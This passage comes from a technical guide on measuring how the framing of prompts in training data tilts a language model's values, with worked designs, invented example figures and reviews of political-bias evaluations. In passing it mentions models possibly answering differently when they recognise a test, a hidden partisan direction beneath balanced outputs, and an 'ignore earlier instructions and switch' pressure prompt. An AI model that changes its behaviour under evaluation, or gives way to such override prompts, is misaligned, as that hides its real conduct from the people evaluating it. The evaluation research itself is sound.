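Training that favors one value can also strengthen others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train eight models toward each of 15 values. They selected pairs from four existing preference datasets in which only one response expressed the value, and always rewarded that response.

Models trained toward justice also expressed fairness often, and models trained toward creativity expressed innovation. Less obviously, training toward empathy, honesty or legality made models refuse more harmful requests, while training toward creativity reduced refusals more than training toward violence or deception did. Training toward any of the 15 values made the models more empathetic and more likely to validate the user. In the pricing case, a prompt set that over-teaches equity might also change how readily the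 model agrees with customers, and a test of equity alone would not detect that change.

It is unclear how much of this comes from training, because the main results are for models that also had a system prompt telling them to express the value. For the chat version of Mistral, training alone raised the average share of answers expressing the target value from 2.8% to 4.5%. The system prompt alone raised it to 42.9%, and the two together raised it to 48.8%. The labels were also more reliable for some values than for others. Human annotators confirmed the target value in 99% of the examples labelled as violence but only 38% of those labelled as empathy.

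The prompts also differed between values, because each training set contained the conversations that suited its value. Some of the side effects could therefore come from the kinds of questions in each set rather than from the value in the responses.

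## Running a controlled training comparison

To find out whether a generator's framing affects a model's values, a developer has to train copies of that model on prompts that ask the same things in different ways. If the questions differ too, comparing the trained models can't show whether the framing or the questions mattered. This is a split-ballot experiment, with each training run counted as one respondent. There may be only four runs for each wording, but the developer can test each trained model on thousands of questions.

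### Four versions of one prompt set

The developer takes a finished prompt set, codes the framing of each prompt, and has a model rewrite the prompts to make four versions, or arms. Every arm asks the same questions, with the same number of prompts in each domain and the same mix of requests. For the filtered pricing set, the arms would look like this:

| Arm | Framing | Favourable / neutral / hostile (%) |
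|---|---|---|
| Own framing | As the generator wrote it | 50 / 40 / 10 |
| Counterbalanced | Both slants equally often | 30 / 40 / 30 |
| Reversed | Each slanted prompt leans equally far the other way | 10 / 40 / 50 |
| Neutral | No slant | 0 / 100 / 0 |

In the counterbalanced arm, a random draw determines which questions get which slant. Otherwise, the questions about hardship might all lean toward equity and the questions about budgets against it.

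The reversed arm tests whether the slant itself causes a difference. If it does, the own-framing and reversed arms should move away from the neutral arm in opposite directions. If slanted prompts have a larger effect only because they are vivid, both arms would move in the same direction.

The untrained model can't replace the neutral arm, because almost any finetuning changes a model. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three copies each of three models on data meant to teach no particular trait. In one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, concern for the user fell by an average of 0.34 standard deviations. When they taught it various unrelated traits, the average drop was 0.99 standard deviations. A developer who only compared the model before and after training could attribute a shift like this to framing. Comparing the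 four arms with each other cancels out any shift they all share.

A model told to change one attribute of a prompt may also change its grammar or tone. *RATE* (2024), a method for finding which features of a text a reward model responds to, addresses this by rewriting the text a second time to reverse the first change. The own-framing arm could likewise use prompts whose slant the rewriter has reversed and then restored, so that both slanted arms include the rewriter's incidental changes. If the restored prompts get different responses than the originals, the rewriter has changed more than the slant.

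The same model should also write the responses for every arm. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on responses from three different models. With two of the three, the trained model's traits shifted toward those of the model that had written its responses (correlations of 0.90 and 0.71). With the third, the correlation was no better than chance.

### Separating the wording from the responses

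A prompt's slant can affect the trained model directly, through the prompt's wording, or indirectly, by changing the response. To separate the two effects, the developer trains each arm under two conditions. In the fixed-response condition, the response writer answers only the neutral version of each question, and the developer pairs that answer with every version. In the rewritten-response condition, the response writer answers each version separately. The neutral arm is the same in both conditions, so the four arms need seven training sets.

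Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) used half of this design in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They kept the questions from two general-purpose training sets and had Llama 3.2 1B write new answers. Training the model on its own answers left it much less willing to fulfil harmful requests than training it on the original answers, although the original answers were harmless too. The finetuning mechanics were the same in both cases, so the answers must have caused most of the difference. A framing experiment also has to keep the answers and change the questions.

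Fixed responses have to make sense under every version of the prompt. "Yes, I would charge them less" answers the plain question about rural prices, but not "How do we fix prices that shut poor rural families out?" An answer that opens with the recommendation ("Charge rural customers less, starting with...") fits both. If many fixed responses read oddly under slanted prompts, the model may learn to be evasive, and this would appear in the results as an effect of framing.

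The direct effect could push the model away from the slant, as the inoculation experiments suggest, while the rewritten responses would probably push it toward the slant. The two effects might cancel, leaving no overall tilt. But a tilt could appear as soon as the developer changed the response writer, so a net effect of zero doesn't show that the framing is harmless.

An eighth training set that pairs neutral prompts with the responses written for the generator's slanted prompts would separate the effects more completely. The inoculation results suggest that a model learns more from slanted responses under neutral prompts than under leading ones, so the size of the indirect effect may depend on which prompts the developer holds fixed.

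### Calculating the tilt and the transfer factor

After training, every copy answers the same test questions, and a judge scores the answers from −1 (against equity) to +1 (for it). The questions should include slanted wordings as well as neutral ones, since a model may learn to follow leading prompts without changing its neutral answers. The developer averages the scores within each run, then averages the runs within each arm. With the counterbalanced arm as the benchmark,

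**learned tilt = mean of own-framing runs − mean of counterbalanced runs**

Dividing this by the data tilt gives the transfer factor. A developer who chooses a different benchmark, such as the mix of framings among real users, needs a training arm with that mix.

The table gives invented results on neutral test questions, with four runs per arm. The data tilts are based on the same assumption as before, that responses to favourable, neutral and hostile prompts lean +0.6, 0 and −0.6 respectively.

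| Arm | Data tilt, rewritten responses | Score, rewritten responses | Score, fixed responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own framing | +0.24 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Counterbalanced | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reversed | −0.24 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

With rewritten responses, the learned tilt is 0.46 − 0.40 = +0.06, and the transfer factor is 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25. With fixed responses, the data tilt is zero, so the transfer factor is undefined and the developer reports the difference itself, −0.02. In this example, the wording alone moved the model 0.02 against the slant, and the change in the responses moved it 0.08 toward the slant.

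The own-framing and reversed arms are equally far from the counterbalanced arm, on opposite sides. Their midpoint is 0.40, close to the neutral arm's 0.41, so most of the difference between arms came from the direction of the slant rather than from the use of slanted prompts.

The transfer factor becomes unreliable when the data tilt is small. If the learned tilt has a margin of error of 0.035, the factor's margin of error is about 0.15 when the data tilt is 0.24, but about 1.2 when the data tilt is 0.03. The larger margin would leave open whether the model ignored the imbalance, exaggerated it or moved the opposite way. The data tilt is also an estimate, subject to errors in coding the prompts and scoring the responses. The developer should therefore report the learned tilt first.

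### How many runs are enough

Two runs on the same data can produce different models, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices. If the scores of runs within an arm have a standard deviation s, and each arm has n runs, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two arms is

**margin = t × s × √(2/n)**

where t allows for having estimated s from only a few runs. With four runs per arm, t is 2.45. If s is 0.02, the margin is 2.45 × 0.02 × 0.707, or about 0.035. The learned tilt in the example would then be between 0.025 and 0.095, and the transfer factor between 0.10 and 0.40, treating the data tilt as exact.

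Two runs per arm would give a margin of error of 0.086, three would give 0.045 and eight would give 0.021. The margin can't be calculated with one run per arm, because there is no measure of how much runs vary. With four runs per arm, a true difference of 0.035 would reach statistical significance only about half the time, and it would have to be nearly 0.05 to do so four times out of five.

Half the difference between the own-framing and reversed arms is a more precise estimate. In the example, it is also +0.06, but its margin of error is about 0.017, half as large. It matches the learned tilt only if the model responds equally strongly to both slants, which can be checked using the counterbalanced arm.

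A standard deviation of 0.02 may be optimistic. Fraser and colleagues finetuned each of their models five times with different seeds and measured the share of harmful requests that each resulting model fulfilled. The widest range was 0.73 to 0.82. That range across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04, which would put the margin for four runs per arm at about 0.07. However, all the finetuned models in this comparison were more harmful than the originals, and the effect was so large that a single run would have shown its direction.

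The variation between runs also depends on what the developer measures. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points across three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model with different seeds, a larger difference than any change to the data or training recipe had produced. The language and length of the model's written reasoning hardly varied. The paper advises measuring this variation before testing any changes. In a framing experiment, the developer would first train several copies on the neutral set, then use the spread of their equity scores to decide how many runs each arm needs.

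### Why more test questions don't help much

Extra test questions measure each trained model more precisely, but they don't show what another run would have produced. The observed variation between runs has two sources, which add as squares:

**s² = (variation from training)² + (noise in the test)²**

If training contributes a standard deviation of 0.018 and a 500-question test contributes 0.009, the combined standard deviation, s, is about 0.02. Using ten times as many questions reduces the test's contribution to below 0.003, but s only falls to 0.018. With four runs per arm, the margin narrows from 0.035 to 0.032, and no number of questions could bring it below 0.031. Keeping 500 questions and doubling the runs to eight per arm would narrow it to 0.021.

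*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, makes the same distinction. It treats a single training run as enough to establish a quantity that many prompts can measure precisely within that run, such as how much a technique speeds up a model's output, but not a two-point gain in accuracy from training, because the variation between seeds is larger than the gain.

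Adding more questions still helps cover more of the value. If all the test questions are about internet prices, extra runs will measure the tilt on that topic very precisely but won't measure it on equity in hospitals.

Using the same seeds in each arm sometimes reduces the number of runs needed. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends training both versions with the same set of seeds and comparing the runs that share a seed. In a framing experiment, those runs would see the questions in the same order. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows that pairing helps only when a seed that gives a high score in one arm also tends to give a high score in the other.

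With few runs, pairing narrows the margin only if the paired scores are fairly strongly correlated. Four pairs give only four differences from which to estimate the variation, so t rises from 2.45 to 3.18, and the correlation must exceed about 0.4 to make up for this. At a correlation of 0.5, the margin is 0.032 instead of 0.035, and at zero it grows to 0.045. The developer should choose the method of analysis before seeing the results, because picking whichever gives the narrower margin makes false findings more likely.

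If all four runs in an arm use the same 5,000 prompts, the result applies only to that prompt set. To draw a conclusion about the generator, the developer needs to have it write a new set for each run, preferably in new domains, and make every arm's training data from each set. Scores will probably vary more between runs, but that variation has to be counted when judging whether this generator tilts this model.

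### What can go wrong

A difference between arms may have a cause other than framing, and a lack of difference may only mean that the experiment was too weak. Most of these problems leave signs:

| Problem | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting changed the question | Readers who don't know the purpose say that two versions ask different things | Drop the question from every arm |
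| Prompts differ in length or difficulty | Word counts differ, or arms get different scores on unrelated tests such as maths | Match the prompts again and retrain |
| The filter treated the arms differently | Arms lose different numbers of prompts, or lose them from different domains | If one version fails, drop the question from every arm |
| Training was too weak | No arm values equity much more than the untrained model does | Strengthen the training before judging the framing |
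| Too few runs | Leaving out one run changes the sign, or the margin includes both zero and a tilt large enough to matter | Add a planned batch of runs |

A change in meaning is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because it can produce the same pattern as a real framing effect. When Nie and colleagues rewrote statements about conformity in active language, they may have changed the meaning from obedience to good organisation. The safest versions keep the facts, the person asking and the decision the same, and change only what the prompt assumes or puts first.

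Dropping every question with a failed version keeps the arms equal, but it may remove the most contested questions, where framing has the most influence. The developer should therefore report how many questions each arm would have lost if filtered separately. The developer can also measure the filter's effect on the model by adding an arm that is filtered as usual, then refilled to 5,000 with replacement prompts.

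Training is too weak to change the target trait often enough to need its own check. Hunter and colleagues excluded 24 of their 240 runs and prompting tests because these did not change the trait they targeted. One pass through the data had no measurable effect on the largest model, so the researchers used three. If they had compared two framings after one pass, they would have found no difference, even if the framing would have mattered with more training.

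Adding runs can also mislead if the developer adds them only when the result is disappointing and stops as soon as it looks convincing. It is better to decide in advance on the main comparison, the number of runs and the smallest tilt worth correcting. In the pricing case, the developer might decide that a tilt below 0.03 doesn't matter. An interval from −0.01 to +0.02 would then be a useful negative result, while one from −0.03 to +0.06 would not show whether the tilt is large enough to matter.

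### Forecasting from the training data

Seven training sets with four runs each make 28 runs, which is practical for a small model but not for a large one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to predict from the data how a model's values will change, without training it.

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (2026), tried this on Olmo 3 7B Instruct, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. Values related to safety became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. To predict the changes during DPO, the researchers used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text:

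1. For each value, they took example responses that express it and worked out the direction in which it moves the activations.
2. For each DPO pair, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one.
3. They averaged these differences over the dataset and measured how far the average points in each value's direction.
4. They ranked the values by the result.

The third step uses a dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the average difference is (0.3, −0.1), the direction for equity is (0.6, 0.8) and the direction for efficiency is (0.8, −0.6). Equity scores 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10, and efficiency scores 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30.

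The method predicts that efficiency will gain relative to equity. Equity's positive score doesn't mean that equity will rise, because the directions for different values overlap a lot and a dataset can score positively on nearly all of them. The method also doesn't predict how large the changes will be.

The forecast ranking had a correlation of 0.741 with the actual one, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. But Sun and colleagues found that most of the change in values during DPO came from Olmo refusing fewer requests. On their test, some values score highest when a model refuses. For example, refusing to reproduce a protected text scores highly on respect for intellectual property. These values all fall when a model refuses less, so a method can rank hundreds of values fairly well by detecting only that the data discourages refusals. The researchers think their method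 is probably doing this.

They also wrote new test questions designed not to draw refusals. The changes in values were still related to refusal, though less strongly, and the forecasts did better than chance for most of the models they tried. A surplus of prompts favourable to equity probably wouldn't change how often a model refuses, so forecasts of a framing effect would lose much of the signal that produced the 0.741.

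Using 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions to using all of it, which suggests that the signal was spread throughout the data. It also means the forecast takes very little compute. But a 1% sample of 200,000 pairs contains 2,000 pairs, while a 1% sample of 5,000 prompts contains only 50. If a tenth of the prompts are hostile, the smaller sample would include about five hostile prompts, too few to show how they affect the average.

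The forecast was wrong on one dataset. It predicted that training would make Olmo safer, because the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones. But the chosen responses were less safe than what Olmo would have written by itself, and training on them made Olmo less safe. For SFT, which has no rejected responses, the researchers compared each training response with the model's own response to the same prompt. That comparison could in principle pick up the direct effect of a leading prompt, because the prompt would already slant the model's own response, but nobody appears to have tested this. On SFT data, forecasts from activations were generally less accurate than forecasts from text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent the meaning of a text.

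Training also isn't symmetrical in the way the method assumes. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a set of DPO pairs, the forecast only changed sign, but the actual changes toward safety were larger than the earlier changes away from it. In a framing experiment, this kind of asymmetry would show up in the reversed arm but not in the forecast.

Ai2, the institute that makes Olmo, says the company Goodfire has used the same open training pipeline for a similar purpose. Goodfire tries to predict which behaviours preference training will strengthen or suppress, an approach it calls predictive data debugging.

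### Forecasting from the value being taught

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, whose pipeline for generating single-value training sets was described at the start, tried to predict how training on one value affects others. They trained four base models on each of 49 values, separately with SFT and DPO, and measured the effect on 66 values. Their score divides the change in a value by the most it could have risen or fallen. If a model upholds honesty in 60% of test situations before training and 70% afterwards, the score is 0.25, because it gained 10 of a possible 40 points. If it falls to 45% instead, the score is −0.25, because it lost 15 of a possible 60. The average score for the value being taught was between 0.26 and 0.42, depending on the model and method.

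The forecast gave each value a direction, based on the difference in a model's activations between responses that support the value and those that oppose it. It predicted that training on one value would strengthen another more if their directions were more alike. The best methods of this kind reached a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects. Comparing written descriptions of the values reached only 0.05, so two values with similar descriptions in a specification may not affect each other in training.

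Even a perfect forecast of this kind would reach only about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. The limit may be lower elsewhere. In the SFT runs by Hunter and colleagues, the effect of one trait on another had a correlation of only 0.18 with the reverse effect.

In its standard form, this method can't compare framings. It takes the value, not the prompts, as input, so it would make the same forecast for all four arms. The researchers tried replacing their general examples of each value with the real DPO pairs. This made no significant difference to one activation-based method and made another significantly worse.

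Comparing the directions of different values can help a developer choose what else to test. If the direction for equity is close to the direction for siding with customers, the developer can add questions about customers before training starts. Researchers grouped 266 values by the similarity of their directions in a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. They describe the four resulting clusters as concern for relationships and emotional growth; rigorous reasoning and good work; the welfare of society; and professional and intellectual integrity. Values in the same cluster tended to have similar effects in training, more so than values grouped by two earlier classifications.

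The directions also helped to predict how firmly a model holds a set of values. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 64 sets of six values, then added a reply that went against those values to a conversation and had the user ask for more. Models trained on sets whose values had more similar directions returned to those values more often (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions was not significantly related to how often the models returned to them.

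### When a forecast is enough

Training a different model is often a better guide than any of these calculations. In the experiments by Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, the pattern of effects in one model had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.94 with the pattern in another when both used the same training method, even between models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Between SFT and DPO it was only 0.58 to 0.69. Hunter and colleagues compared several cheap forecasts of how SFT on one trait changes others:

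| Forecast | Rank correlation with the actual changes |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the model to show the trait, without training | 0.58 |
| The average change when teaching other traits | 0.58 |
| Predictions by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |

The third forecast does not use information about which trait the training teaches, yet it performs as well as the second. Much of what these methods predict is therefore the general drift that comes with finetuning. This drift cancels out in a comparison between arms, so a forecast that predicts it well may be useless for predicting a difference between framings.

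A small model can serve as a pilot for a large one, with some caution. These correlations describe how values affect each other, and models differ more in how they react to framing than in those effects. In Parikh's tests, the same "right?" lowered agreement in some models and raised it in others. Before relying on a pilot, the developer should run the matched-framing test on both models. If they react to the slants in opposite directions, the effect measured in the pilot may even have the wrong sign for the large model.

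Another possibility is to train the large model only partway. In *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, Luo, Wang and Tang (2026) divide forecast error into a part that would remain even after observing the whole run and a part that shrinks as more of the run is observed. They argue that the second part can't shrink faster than a power of the amount of training. If that power is one half, observing four times as much training at most halves this part of the error, so at some point a longer trial improves the forecast too little to justify the extra compute.

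Their work concerns a model's final performance. Bhatia and colleagues found that values shift mostly early in SFT, so short runs of the own-framing and reversed arms might show the direction of any tilt. Like full runs, these short runs would need to be repeated with different seeds.

A language model can also read the data and suggest what to test for. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) gives a judge model a whole dataset and asks which behaviours a model trained on it would show, even on unrelated prompts. The judge has to tie each prediction to a feature of the data and make it specific enough to test. Because Claude's predictions did only modestly well in the comparison above, these predictions are better for choosing tests than for deciding that a dataset is safe.

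Forecasts are good enough for deciding which of 66 values to examine first, or which of ten generators to test in a full experiment, but not yet for approving a prompt set. This is because they predict rankings rather than amounts, and the studies above tested them on changes of value or dataset, which are usually much larger than a change of framing.

A developer who runs many framing experiments could record, before each one, which arm it expects to favour the value more, then compare that forecast with the trained models. Guessing would be right in at least nine of ten clear cases only about 1% of the time. If the forecasts do that well, the developer could rely on them for the direction of the tilt in similar prompt sets, with the same model and training method, and keep the full experiment for new generators and new models.

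## Measuring the trained model without adding new framing

A training comparison ends with every copy of the model answering a set of test questions, and those questions have framings too. A slanted question can make a neutral model appear to favour one side. It can also hide a real difference between copies if the wording raises every score close to the top of the scale, because a copy that learned to favour equity will then score much like one that didn't. Comparing the copies removes the effect of the wording if it shifts all their scores equally, but copies trained on different framings may react to it differently.

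### Neutral prompts that leaned

Chalkidis measured how much a test's construction can matter by comparing two ways of writing prompts about three policy issues (climate change, immigration and the adoption of AI) and three international conflicts. Templated prompts follow IssueBench, for which Röttger and colleagues turned real users' requests into 3,916 templates such as "write a blog about", each followed by a phrase naming an issue. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other prompts from a description of each topic and 20 real examples. Each method supplied 50 prompts for every combination of topic, type of request (information, opinion or writing) and user's stance (neutral or on either side).

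GPT 5.4 mini answered all the prompts, and three judge models rated each answer on a scale from −2 to +2. Across the 18 combinations of topic and request with a neutral stance, answers to the templated prompts were 0.48 points from neutral on average, compared with 0.07 for the model-written prompts. The templated prompts produced the larger lean in 14 combinations and the model-written prompts in three, with one tie. Chalkidis attributes the lean to the inserted phrases, because the answers leaned in the same direction as the phrases.

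An inserted phrase has to name the topic and fit grammatically into every template, which makes a neutral one hard to write. The climate change phrase was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which can sound as if the problem is serious enough to need a response. Answers to requests for information with this phrase leaned toward urgent climate action, averaging −1.63. Answers to templates written for the urgent side had the same average, so a test built only from templates would have suggested that a user's support for urgent action makes no difference to the answer. With model-written prompts, the average was −0.39 for neutral users and −0.78 for users on the urgent side.

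Averaging over 50 templates didn't remove the slant, because the same phrase recurred in them. Chalkidis had already chosen the least suggestive phrases available. An earlier version that mentioned the severity of climate change produced an even larger slant.

Templates can also hide a model's reaction to framing, because some writing templates, such as "Write a reply to an article about X", don't say what the reply should argue. When writing requests were meant to favour the Israeli side of the Israel–Palestine conflict, responses to the templated requests had a lean of −0.06, while responses to the model-written ones had a lean of −1.02.

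Climate change and the war in Ukraine account for about 85% of the gap between the two methods on neutral prompts. On the other four topics, answers to templated prompts were only about 0.09 from neutral. Grok 4.3 showed a similar overall pattern, but the size of the gap may differ in other models.

None of this proves that 0.07 is correct. Chalkidis didn't collect answers to real users' prompts because the chat logs had too few of them, with more than 50 in only 7 of 54 combinations. One model wrote all the synthetic prompts, so they all reflect how that model portrays a neutral user. An average near zero can come from balanced answers or from answers biased in opposite directions that cancel out.

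The case for using model-written prompts depends partly on how realistic they are. Three people and three models each ranked the prompts within 120 sets by how likely a real person was to type them. Each set contained one real, one templated and one model-written prompt, matched for topic, request and stance. The table shows how often each kind ranked first.

| Ranked by | Real | Model-written | Templated |
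|---|---|---|---|
| People | 39.2% | 36.1% | 24.7% |
| Models | 39.5% | 45.0% | 15.5% |

The models ranked model-written prompts ahead of real ones overall only because of the requests for opinions. For requests for information and writing, they ranked real prompts first more often. They also agreed with each other much more than the people did (0.65 against 0.21 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement), so models seem to recognise templated prompts more easily than people do. That matters if a model answers differently when it recognises a test, but Chalkidis didn't check whether it does.

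### Learning an option number instead of an opinion

A multiple-choice question avoids some of these problems because it needs no judge to interpret the answer, but its results can be ambiguous. Suppose a training set often includes the question "Should an internet company charge rural customers less? 1. Yes 2. No" and the answer is always "1". The model could learn to favour the discount, or it could learn that "1" is the answer to this question. A test that keeps the options in the same order would give the same result either way.

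Liu and colleagues trained their models on numbered options like these, using different mixes of two groups' answers. They then retested the models with the original question format and four variations:

- Two variations changed the surrounding text, by asking for the model's own view or by saying that there was no right answer. The results stayed broadly similar.
- One replaced the numbers with letters. This weakened the link between the training mix and the model's answers, slightly after SFT alone and much more on some of the longer training paths.
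- One reversed the options but still numbered them from 1 upwards. In most cases this reversed the trend, so that a larger share of one group's answers in training made the model agree with that group less.

A model that had learned only opinions would have kept its score when the options moved. One that had learned only numbers would have switched sides on every two-option question. Testing in both orders gives a rough way to separate the two:

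**score from content = (original + reversed) / 2**

**shift from option numbers = (original − reversed) / 2**

Suppose a model's agreement with one group is 0.80 with the options in their original order and 0.30 with the order reversed. Its content score is then 0.55, and the option numbers raised the original score by 0.25. The model's apparent lean toward the group shrinks from 30 points above an even balance to 5. The formulas assume that the two effects add and that the groups' answers swap places when the options are reversed. The second assumption can fail with four options. If one group chose option 1 and the other chose option 3, a model that habitually answers "1" would, after the reversal, pick an option that neither group chose.

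The transfer factors of 1.2 to 1.7 given earlier for trained questions come from the original order, so they partly measure how well the models learned which numbers to pick. This can't explain all of the transfer, because it also occurred in student models trained on maths solutions.

Training on opinions isn't the only cause of this sensitivity. Liu and colleagues gave the same five formats to three ordinary chat models. With the options reversed, each model's choices differed from its choices in the other formats on about half the questions (47% to 51%), compared with 36% to 39% for the original format. A developer who uses closed questions should therefore shuffle the options in training and test every question in both orders.

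### Paired political prompts

Two large laboratories test their models' politics with open-ended requests from opposing sides. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five prompts per topic ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. One charged prompt about the Mexican border contains the phrase "racist border militarization", and the other begins "Our country is being invaded". GPT-5 thinking grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a valid reason.

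The scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than the older ones, whose worst-case scores were 0.107 (GPT-4o) and 0.138 (o3). Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias. Charged prompts produced more, and the liberal ones had a stronger effect than the conservative ones.

Splitting the results by slant helps show when a prompt's slant affects the model's answers. But the score measures how much bias a response contains, not which side it favours, so it can't replace a measure of political lean. The five prompts on a topic are also different questions, so some difference between the answers would be reasonable even from an unbiased model. On young motherhood, for example, the neutral prompt is "Are young moms happy?", while the charged conservative one is about why so many young women think of children as a curse.

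OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show signs of political bias. That figure depends on both how rarely users ask politically slanted questions and how the model answers them. It describes what a typical user encounters, but a developer could not use it to predict how the model would answer a slanted question.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's responses to pairs of prompts that request the same kind of help for opposite sides of an issue. The set contains 1,350 pairs across 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories and jokes. A grader checks whether the model helped both sides with similar depth and evidence, whether it acknowledged opposing arguments, and whether it refused.

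Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 94% and 97% for even-handedness, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. The two Claude models scored almost the same, but Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. The even-handedness score therefore doesn't show whether a model argues both sides within an answer or argues each side equally well when asked.

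A pair of opposing prompts can expose a bias that a neutral question misses. For example, a model might give a balanced account of rural pricing, but write three careful paragraphs for a user who wants the discount and only a few bullet points for one who opposes it. A test made only of opposing pairs would miss the reverse case, where a model helps both users equally but favours the discount when nobody has taken a side.

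The published scores don't isolate the effect of training, because Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without them. Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed. A developer who wants to know what finetuning taught a model should test it without such instructions, then add them in a separate test if the deployed model will use them.

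Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader and also one of the models under test. GPT-5 agreed with 92% of its judgments on even-handedness, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other 85% of the time. As with model coders, agreement is weak evidence that the judgments are right. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports one difference between the two graders, which is that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the user asked.

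Both laboratories' tests focus on American politics, and Anthropic's covers only one prompt and one response at a time. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also has a section on political bias and even-handedness.

### Balanced answers and partisan structure

A model may give balanced answers because it has no political preference, or because training has stopped a preference from reaching its answers. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, looked for signs of the second in Llama 3.1 8B, using a direction in the model's activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. The direction came from 190,491 tweets by members of Congress.

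Tam gave the base model and the chat model made from it 84 unfinished sentences, mostly on political or historical subjects. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the chat model described the proposal neutrally. Scores along the partisan direction spanned 1.75 points in the base model and 0.40 in the chat model.

The direction still existed in the chat model. In earlier work, pushing the chat model's activations along it had produced partisan text, sometimes with the opposite of the intended slant. In a new experiment, Tam pushed activations along narrower directions linked to particular talking points. The base model's political text changed to match them, while the chat model's stayed balanced. Tam concludes that training left the partisan structure in place but cut most of its influence on what the model writes.

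This is limited evidence of a hidden preference, because any model that can tell a Republican tweet from a Democratic one must represent the difference somehow, and the structure may reflect only knowledge about politics. The study also covers a single small model from 2024. Because the direction came from the chat model, Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan.

Internal measurements can also add a slant. The chat model's average score was on the Republican side, although its text was neutral. Tam traced about two thirds of that score to a constant that reflects the congressional tweets used to build the measuring tool. Much of the rest came from a feature that responds to formal, itemised writing, a style more common among Republicans in the tweets that activated the feature most.

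A model's answers alone can show how it responds to the kinds of prompt tested, at the settings used, but not why it responds that way or how it would respond to pressure the test left out. Liu and colleagues found that Llama models that all favoured Democratic answers after three stages of training differed widely in how they responded to pressure. The table groups these models by their preference after the first stage and shows what share of the answers matching the Democratic majority switched to match the Republican majority after each kind of pressure.

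| Preference after first stage | Prompt says to ignore earlier instructions and switch | Further training on 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 54% | 41% |
| Democratic | 11% | 28% |
| Republican | 6% | 83% |

The models that had started out Republican were the hardest to shift with a prompt, even though further training shifted them most easily. An ordinary opinion test would have missed this difference, because it would have classed all three groups as favouring the Democrats. A developer who expects others to finetune the model should therefore include a short round of opposing training in the test.

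### A test plan

A developer can reduce these problems by fixing the test before training and giving every copy the same questions. For the pricing case, the plan could look like this:

1. **Use another source for the prompts.** Start with real users' messages where there are enough of them, and fill the gaps with prompts from people or from a different family of models. Check that none of them repeats a training prompt in other words.
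2. **Write several framings of each question.** Include favourable, neutral and hostile versions that ask the same thing, with at least two wordings of each. Have people who don't know the intended slant label them.
3. **Ask open and closed questions.** Let the model answer freely, then ask the same questions with fixed options in both orders.
4. **Hide the framing from the judge.** Do this as in the matched-framing test, and compare a sample of the judge's scores with people's.
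5. **Report mean lean and sensitivity separately.** Count refusals on their own, since a change in how often a model refuses can look like a change in its values.

A prompt generator's habits can affect both training and testing. If its "neutral" questions favour equity, a test written by the same generator will have the same slant. If the model has tied its concern for equity to the generator's style, the test will also overstate how much of that concern real users see. Reporting results separately for each prompt source would reveal this. Chalkidis suggests mixing prompts from several generators, which should dilute the habits of any one of them, though not habits they share.

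An open question lets the model lay out both sides, while a closed one shows which side it picks when it has to choose. Tam argues that the left-leaning bias that many earlier studies found may come from forcing models to choose. That can't be the whole explanation, because Röttger and colleagues used open writing requests and still found that all eight of their models were closer to Democratic than Republican voters on a set of 20 issues. Their requests were templated, however, so inserted phrases may have contributed to this result.

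The judge needs checking against people as well as against other models. Röttger and colleagues had people label 500 responses before they chose a judge. When the best judge made an error, it usually confused a wholly one-sided response with a mostly one-sided one, and it almost never mistook support for opposition. Such a judge is good enough to tell which way a model leans but less reliable for comparing small differences in how strongly models lean.

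Mean lean is the average over equal numbers of favourable, neutral and hostile prompts. Sensitivity is half the difference between the favourable and hostile leans, as in the matched-framing test. These invented results are for two trained models, on the scale from −1 (against equity) to +1 (for it):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lean on favourable prompts | +0.45 | +0.90 |
| Lean on neutral prompts | +0.40 | +0.40 |
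| Lean on hostile prompts | +0.35 | −0.10 |
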